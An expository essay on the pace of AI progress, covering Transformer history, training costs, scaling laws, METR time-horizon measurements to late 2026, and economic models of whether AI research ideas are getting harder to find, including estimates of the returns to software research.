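In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer, a network design they tested on translation. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. Details from the start of a long sentence tended to get lost, and the computer had to finish each word before starting the next.

For each word, a Transformer calculates how relevant every other word is, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the words in those proportions. When it processes "its" in "the ship sailed because its crew was ready", it might give "ship" a weight of 0.7. It learns through backpropagation how to score relevance. This operation, known as attention, was about three years old when the Transformer appeared, but researchers had used it as an addition to networks that processed one word at a time. The Transformer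 dropped this sequential processing, so a graphics chip could work on the whole sentence at once. The new idea was valuable largely because it let researchers use more compute, so it is hard to separate the idea's contribution from that of the compute.

OpenAI then trained Transformers to predict the next word in a text. This needs no labels, so much of the web could serve as training data. In 1999, Mahoney had proposed text prediction as the route to conversation. GPT-3, from 2020, was new mainly in its size, with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern called its design obsolete because it dated from early 2018. Yet GPT-3 could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, whereas GPT-2 had mostly needed special training for each task.

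### A thousand dollars or a billion

The final training runs for AlexNet and the Transformer were cheap. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $500 each. The largest Transformer in the 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips, and Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that renting the chips for that run would cost between $289 and $981.

Making such networks broadly capable cost far more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of training the 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. Because chips keep some of their value after a training run, the estimates include only the value lost during the run, plus energy. By these estimates, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

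| Training run | Year | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | $1,000 to buy the cards |
| Largest original Transformer | 2017 | $289 to $981 to rent the chips |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy |
| Largest run if the trend continues | start of 2027 | $1 billion |

The last row comes from multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.4 for each of the nearly four years after its release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that training runs would cost close to a billion dollars as early as 2024, so the trend may be too low.

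These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the total cost. The AlexNet and Transformer papers also depended on years of earlier work, and on chips that others had spent billions of dollars developing. Still, a small laboratory could have afforded the decisive runs. Goertzel's 2010 budget included about $700,000 a year for hardware and an office, enough to rent chips for several hundred runs like the Transformer's.

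By 2024 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $200 billion a year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, from April 2026, put total spending on data centres and chips in the hundreds of billions. Using the models for research has become expensive too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at customer prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than four times what Goertzel had allowed for a member of staff.

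### How DeepMind and OpenAI outgrew their first budgets

DeepMind and OpenAI both began as small teams aiming at general intelligence, so they are the closest thing to a test of Goertzel's plan. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its British accounts show losses of about £300 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018. Some of the money went on compute. Gwern cites an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, used half as much training compute as GPT-3 did three years later.

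OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, but it eventually received only about $130 million in donations. In 2016 it had 52 employees and spent about $11 million. Goertzel had asked for 33 people and $5 million a year, a plan of similar size. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget, and its leaders concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars a year. They set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

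A team of about 50 could do important research, but it couldn't have made GPT-4 on its first budget, because GPT-4's hardware cost about 70 times what OpenAI spent in 2016. Goertzel's plan allocated more than 85% of the money to people, whereas computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

### What ten times the compute buys

Companies were willing to pay for these runs partly because they could predict some of the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured how a language model's error, or loss, falls as its training compute rises. The loss is an average over many words, and it is higher when the model gives the correct next word a lower probability. For a word given a probability of one in 20, the loss is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Jelinek's perplexity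 expresses the same quantity on a different scale, where a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula, where *C* is the training compute and *K* is a constant:

loss = (K / C)^0.054

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.054, or 0.883, a drop of about 12%. In an imaginary series of models, the smallest run costs $1 million and gives a loss of 3.

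| Cost of the run | Loss | Fall in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | | 20 |
| $10 million | 2.65 | 0.35 | 14 |
| $100 million | 2.34 | 0.31 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 2.07 | 0.27 | 8 |
| $10 billion | 1.82 | 0.24 | 6 |

The first extra $9 million lowers the loss by 0.35, and the next extra $90 million lowers it by 0.31, so each dollar buys about an eleventh as much improvement. To halve the loss, a developer would need about 375,000 times as much compute. These are severe diminishing returns, but a developer can calculate them before buying the chips, which funders of Webmind or Cyc had no comparable way to do.

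Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, which the formula omits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, adds this floor and treats the exponent as a local measurement that can change with the conditions. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted an exponent of about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. Under a simple power law, these exponents would cut the loss by 23% and 7% for each tenfold rise in compute, so returns may diminish faster than the table suggests.

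Better methods can also lower the loss without more compute. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had a quarter as many weights as an earlier DeepMind model, was trained on more text with about the same compute, and did better.

Mahoney's compression tests had measured almost the same thing, and in them each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same gain. Under the scaling law each gain is 12% smaller than the one before, which is hard to distinguish from a constant gain over two or three tenfold increases. The difference matters over a longer range. If every tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.35, the model in the table would predict text perfectly after fewer than nine of them, which is impossible. Mahoney's forecast extended the constant-gain trend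 over eight tenfold increases.

Still, Mahoney's estimate of the compute needed was reasonable. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 calculations on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, or roughly 2.5 × 10^11 calculations per character. This was about 1/400 of Mahoney's figure of 10^14 for human-level prediction. Developers would have needed decades to get that close if their budgets had stayed constant, but their budgets rose.

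A falling loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using a test that gives much lower losses than those in the table. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of them. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. Below 0.8, models became much more capable at mathematics and computer security. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

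### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people thought that progress was levelling off. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 thought that scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the survey report, said that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. He wasn't a habitual pessimist, having defended the field in 2003 when Minsky called it brain-dead.

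Russell blamed the underlying design. He thought the networks store concepts piecemeal, which takes enormous amounts of data and leaves gaps. For example, he said ordinary people can beat "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting such gaps. Others expected developers to run out of human-written text before 2030. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just matched expensive American models at a fraction of the cost, which made the spending look wasteful. Thomas Dietterich, who contributed to the report, was more patient and noted that large technical advances have often taken 10 to 20 years to produce benefits.

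OpenAI's measurements support part of the complaint. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. One exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The measurement may be misleading, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years and admits that its test set is small. But the figures match what Russell saw from outside, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to report steady gains.

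The models improved anyway, because developers put more effort into what happens after a model has learned to predict text. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models. It had used reinforcement learning, which Samuel's checkers program anticipated, to reward the model for long chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

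Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought that much larger training runs might make progress very fast that year, but it was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Both sides of the plateau debate could find support in this. The 76% may have been right about the question they were asked, since the survey was about scaling up and progress had come to depend on a new way of training. But anyone who took their answer to mean that language models would soon stop improving was wrong.

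OpenAI's loss then began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell much further by GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation by its own models. Microsoft ran the same test on its own model and got 0.819, close to the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, so the improvement is not limited to OpenAI.

### How long a task models can finish

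The most widely used record of progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models by their 50% time horizon. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take these people an hour.

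Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures for several models.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 |

The horizon grew throughout the supposed plateau, and its growth sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

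Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer and harder tasks because the best models could already complete nearly all the old ones. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

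*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had started with small amounts of reinforcement learning, so they could multiply the compute they used for it many times without spending much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The argument is sound, but the November results show no slowdown yet.

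The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could then have a true horizon between 12 and 62 hours.

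Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes falls within that range and o1's 40 minutes is just above it, so most of the tenfold gain between them was easier than it looks. The later rise from 40 minutes to 27 hours was harder. This fits the complaints of 2024 rather well and makes the progress since then more impressive.

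From August to October 2026, METR staff also examined unpublished data at Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times faster.

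Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. A doubling is plausible, but the 80% figure deserves much less confidence.

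### What models can do in December 2026

The clearest achievements are in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. By comparison, Newell and Simon's 1956 program proved theorems already in a textbook.

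On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the best models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. Models do less well on everyday research work. In October, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

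A success rate of 46% at two to four hours is far below what one would expect from METR's 27 hours, partly because METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, and an expert in that exact area can be up to ten times as fast. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, agents can handle tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and concludes that real abilities are growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

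That goes too far. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's pace, it would have nearly quadrupled, and OpenAI's figures are too coarse to show whether its agents improved that quickly.

Models are weakest on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article points out that the choice of a new research direction is also hard to check, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

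For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

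## Measuring whether AI ideas are getting harder to find

AI models in 2026 can do far more than those of 2012, but the companies that build them spend thousands of times as much on training and employ many more researchers. Progress could look this fast even if each idea now takes far more effort to find than the last one did. Checking this means dividing progress by effort, as economists have tried to do for other technologies.

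### Progress divided by effort

In the best-known attempt, Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the percentage by which a technology improves each year, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Moore's Law suits this calculation because chip density doubled about every two years for decades, so the percentage hardly changed. The number of researchers needed for each doubling has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved about every ten years.

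They found similar declines in farming, medicine and drug development. For the US economy as a whole, they used total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. By their count, the number of researchers grew by about 5% a year from 1948 to 2014, doubling roughly every 13 years. Total factor productivity grew by only about 1.4% a year, with no lasting acceleration. They concluded that research productivity halves every 13 years.

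### Disputes about what to count

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chapter in an OECD book uses crop yields to illustrate the problem. If a constant number of researchers raises a crop's yield by 1.5 units a year, annual growth falls from 1.5% when the yield is 100 units to 1.0% when it reaches 150. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research productivity falls by a third. Their critics reply that the same number of people still add the same amount of grain every year.

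AI has no natural unit like a tonne of wheat, so the choice of unit matters even more. If a team of constant size adds 50 rating points to a chess program every year, the program's rating grows 2.5% a year when it is at 2,000 but only 1.7% when it is at 3,000, so ideas seem to be getting harder to find. But rating points can also be converted into the extra computing that would produce the same gain. For the chess program Stockfish, doubling the computing adds about 99 points, so gaining 50 points a year is equivalent to increasing computing by about 42% a year. Measured this way, the growth rate does not decline.

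Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, though a graduate of 1949 was a very different worker from a graduate of 2015. They also had to drop some promising cases, such as the enormous fall in the price of light, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it and they couldn't decide which research to count.

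*Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises Alexey Guzey's objections that total factor productivity doesn't measure innovation and that a handful of selected industries can't establish a general trend. Guzey's answer to whether research productivity is falling was "We don't really know."

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found that the number of researchers hardly helps to explain total factor productivity. If researchers had no effect, a link at least as strong as the one they found would still turn up by chance about 13% of the time. Anyone who thinks more researchers caused the growth needs other reasons to believe it, though the paper doesn't conclude that research is useless.

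Klüppel and Knott (2022), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, found that US firms with a larger stock of knowledge produce more new knowledge, the opposite of what we would expect if earlier discoveries used up the good ideas. But a firm can also learn from other firms' discoveries, so firms that know more may be better at research even as research gets harder across the whole field.

The Moore's Law result is probably right in direction, because effort would still have risen even if the 18-fold estimate were much too high. The 13-year figure for the whole economy is much less reliable.

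### A formula for producing ideas

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published a formula in 1995 that most of this research uses:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, *R* is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents describe how research works:

- λ (lambda) is how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people duplicate one another's work.
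- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do. If β is 0.5, a constant team will be working at half its original pace by the time the technology is four times as good.

If β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount every year, as in the crop example. So the two sides of that dispute could agree that β is 1 and disagree only about whether to call constant yearly gains a decline.

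For technology to grow at a steady percentage, rising effort has to cancel out the rising difficulty. If technology grows by 10% a year, difficulty slows the pace by about β × 10% a year. If effort grows by 20%, this speeds the pace up by about λ × 20%. The two cancel when

β × growth of technology = λ × growth of effort

which gives

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of effort

The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. If effort grows by 20% a year and *r* is 1.2, technology grows by 24% a year in the long run. If *r* is 0.5, it grows by 10%. Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy, which would give about 6%.

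The low-hanging-fruit argument implies that β is above zero, which is compatible with any value of *r*. Even with an *r* of 1.2, each idea is harder to find than the one before, and technology keeps growing at 24% only because research effort keeps increasing. With a constant team, growth slows in every one of these cases. So even if Mahoney was right that the easy ideas had gone, how much a rising budget could achieve would still depend on *r*.

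### When software does the research

*r* matters much more if AI systems can do the research themselves. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, considers a world where they do all of it on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same machines. Research effort becomes *c* × *A*, where *c* is the amount of compute, and the formula turns into

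growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the exponent on *A* is positive and each improvement makes the next come faster. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and progress slows. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months by assumption. The first column of results uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the second uses equal values, and the last uses λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6.

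| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 9 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| 10th | 6 months | 12 months | 78 months |

With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 15 years. That can't happen, so something outside the formula would eventually have to stop the runaway progress.

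Progress can still speed up suddenly for a time when *r* is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that, soon after full automation, AI researchers would outnumber today's leading human researchers by several factors of ten. If research effort jumped a hundredfold and λ was only 0.3, progress would immediately become about four times as fast, then gradually slow down.

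### Estimates for chess and other software

To fit the formula, researchers need a long record of both effort and results, and Stockfish has one of the best. Volunteers lend their computers to test every proposed change to the program, so the number of tests per day is a public measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues combined these test counts with about 250 measurements of the program's strength.

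They estimated λ at 0.39, which means doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and β at 0.48, which means doubling the program's efficiency slows later progress by about 28%. The resulting *r* is about 0.83 (standard error 0.15), so it is probably below 1 but could be above it. In this case, effort did help explain the results. If it had no effect, a link this strong would turn up by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

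For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject, and used statistical methods that start with a very wide range of possible values and narrow it with the data.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, Erdil and colleagues' method | 0.25 | not available |
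| Stockfish | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logical satisfiability | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole. But each of the last four estimates relies on a single data point, and Epoch AI puts more weight on the Stockfish estimate. Some also measure the wrong kind of efficiency, because the argument about AI researchers depends on how much computation a finished program needs to run. The computer vision figure measures savings in training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how few examples a program needs to learn.

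Stockfish also shows a weakness in the quickest way of estimating *r*, which is to divide the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing effort by 23%, which gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate of 0.83. The shortcut only works once a technology has settled into its long-run pace, so a young field can look very productive just because it hasn't slowed down yet. If *r* is 0.83 and effort keeps growing by 23% a year, Stockfish's gains would eventually slow to about 19% a year.

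The measure of effort also affects how to interpret Stockfish's *r*. Testing a chess program mostly takes computing, so *r* is better evidence of the returns to running experiments than of the returns to hiring people to think of them.

### How fast methods for AI improve

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also measured progress in computer vision directly, estimating that the compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Anson Ho and others found a very similar rate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists both estimates and a newer one. The newer estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

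| Measure | Estimated gain per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for images, 2012–22 | 2.5-fold | 1.4- to 8-fold |
| Training compute for language, 231 models, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 1.8- to 6-fold |
| Price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.5- to 6.8-fold |

The three central figures agree well, but each range runs from a modest improvement to a very large one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a common scale of capability across many tests and reported direct estimates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

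The language-model rate would compound to a gain of about 20,000-fold in ten years, compared with about 32-fold from Moore's Law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which algorithmic improvements saved far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. The small-run comparison was with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before the Transformer. All the tested improvements together gave only about an eightfold saving over LSTMs in matching a Transformer trained with 10^15 calculations, which is tiny by current standards. At 10^16 calculations the saving could be about 20-fold, still less than ten years of Moore's Law.

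At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the Transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. If the gain were 10,000-fold, the Transformer would account for a factor of about 760 and everything else for a factor of about 13. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and amount of training text that DeepMind's Chinchilla introduced.

These results fit the low-hanging-fruit argument better than the many small changes that Genewein and colleagues describe, because one idea from 2017 produced most of the gains and later ones added much less. But the experiments covered only learning to predict text, so they leave out the reinforcement learning that produced most of the progress after 2024. They could therefore show a slowdown in one method while progress continued through another.

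Estimating *r* from these rates requires a figure for effort, and the available figures differ widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, staff at AI laboratories have grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Another estimate, inferred from a model of AI progress, is 110%. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23%. The rates can be roughly compared in doublings per year, and the central estimate for language-model efficiency is 1.43.

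| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 140% | 1.26 | 1.1 |
| Software researchers, from a model | 110% | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| Staff across the sector | 23% | 0.30 | 4.8 |

Neither the narrow nor the broad count is obviously wrong, because laboratories may do most of the important work but also use ideas from everyone else. A narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a small base, and that lowers *r*. Even with the first count, uncertainty about efficiency alone gives a range for *r* of about 0.7 to 2.1. The calculation also uses the shortcut that overstated Stockfish's returns, and it compares staff growth since 2022 with efficiency gains that mostly came earlier. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether *r* for AI is above or below 1.

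### Why staff and compute are hard to separate

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and compute for experiments has also risen, so it is very hard to tell how much of the progress came from more people.

If a laboratory doubled its staff, quadrupled its compute and tripled the efficiency of its methods every year, you could not tell from its record how much staff and compute each contributed to the efficiency gains. The record would fit perfectly if staff were the only cause and each doubling of staff tripled efficiency. It would fit just as well if compute were the only cause and each of its two doublings a year raised efficiency by about 73%, or if the gains came from any mix of the two.

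The two explanations differ only in what they predict would happen if one input stopped growing. If the laboratory kept doubling its staff without buying more chips, methods would still improve threefold a year under the first explanation but would not improve at all under the second. Whether AI researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of computers depends on which explanation is right.

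More years of data don't help much when two quantities rise together. Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with US data, where effort and technology had a correlation of 0.974. Their 67 years of data were only about as useful as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart, although *r* was easier to estimate.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a calculation that gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third. It uses annual growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of the software. The combined growth in effort is then

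(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

and *r* is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or just under 1. If only the staff grow, a third of the effect remains, and the returns fall to about 0.3. On these numbers, a company that automated its researchers without adding compute would see progress slow down after the first burst.

The two-thirds figure is an assumption, and so is the idea that enough extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of compute. If a large team has too few machines and has to queue for them, the returns to extra researchers could fall close to zero. But better researchers might waste fewer experiments. The essay therefore suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. This would remove the correlation between the two inputs, which is impossible with historical data alone.

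The closest historical test is Moravec's freeze, when the number of AI researchers rose but the computing power available to each program did not. Chess programs, which ran on faster machines, kept improving while vision and speech programs lagged, which suggests that extra researchers are a poor substitute for missing compute. But chess also had a clearer goal, so compute may not explain all of the difference.

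Much of the growth in the total also comes from money rather than ideas. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware becomes about 1.5 times as cost-effective, spending on it rises about 2.5-fold and methods become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase developers' effective computing power about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 45% of the rise, extra spending for 38% and cheaper hardware for 17%. If budgets stopped growing, the 38% would disappear, and methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have less compute to test them on.

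### Counting new words as new ideas

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead counted the ideas themselves in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each distinct noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun is established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as a new idea the first time this happens. After three years without meeting the test it counts as dead, though it can become established again.

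Lu and colleagues divided the modern history of AI into three waves, which began with AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and large language models in about 2022. Each wave brought a burst of new nouns and raised the number of ideas that the field could keep in use at once. The number in use then fell below this new limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. In the current wave, the number has already started to bend downwards while the wave is still growing, but Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure.

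Unlike Mahoney, who thinks people find the easiest ideas first, Lu and colleagues think a success draws so many people to the same approach that the field stops producing the unusual ideas that would lead to the next success. They point out that deep learning itself was a minority interest for decades, and that most of the field had given up on it.

Several of their measurements support the claim that people crowded together. The concentration of attention on popular keywords hardly changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. On this scale, 0 means every keyword gets equal attention and 1 means a single keyword gets all of it. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Among researchers who changed fields, 54% moved into AI, and the most likely to move were mid-career and already fairly well established.

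Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) sorted AI papers by topic and found that topic diversity had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic papers and were more influential.

Nouns are a poor guide to the most important ideas, however. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words long before 2017, so a count of single nouns would miss the central idea of the biggest breakthrough in the data. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which would catch "attention mechanism", but a phrase count still gives the Transformer the same weight as a new name for a minor variation. Both counts can also include product names and fashionable labels, and both would miss a method that cut the cost of training tenfold without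 introducing a new term.

The number of established nouns should rise as a field grows, because rarer words can reach the ten-paper threshold more easily. A fall during rapid growth is therefore a real sign of concentration, but other things could have caused part of it. Companies now keep many of their best methods secret, so those methods never appear in abstracts. Since 2023, many researchers have also used the same few chatbots to help them write, which probably makes their vocabulary more alike.

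The claim that stronger breakthroughs cause faster exhaustion rests on three waves, the last of them incomplete, so it effectively compares AlexNet with the Transformer. Lu and colleagues found the same cycle in structural biology, after a new kind of electron microscopy and again after AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This makes the pattern more believable, but their data can't show whether the pattern slows useful progress. The number of established nouns fell late in the Transformer's wave, in the same years that GPT-3 and Chinchilla appeared, so fewer ideas and much more compute produced better models, at least for a while.

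### AI as a new kind of researcher

All these estimates describe human researchers, who have to study for years before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at how many authors AI papers have and how many earlier papers they cite, and found signs that this burden of knowledge is growing. Teams could also be larger because large experiments need more engineering, but a growing burden is plausible. An AI system avoids much of it, because a model already trained on the literature can run as thousands of copies at once.

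So an idea that is hard for people to find may be easy for AI. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that support this. AI systems produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. They also found faster ways to multiply certain matrices. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in neural networks, and mathematicians had been looking for faster methods since 1969. Judging by human effort alone, anyone would have thought these subjects had no easy results left.

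In terms of the formula, AI could help in two ways. It could just add research effort, which would speed up progress while later ideas still got harder to find. Or it could search where people haven't looked, which would amount to a fresh supply of easy ideas. The mathematical results fit the second description, though a large number of attempts also helps, and nobody has measured how the cost of such results changes from one to the next.

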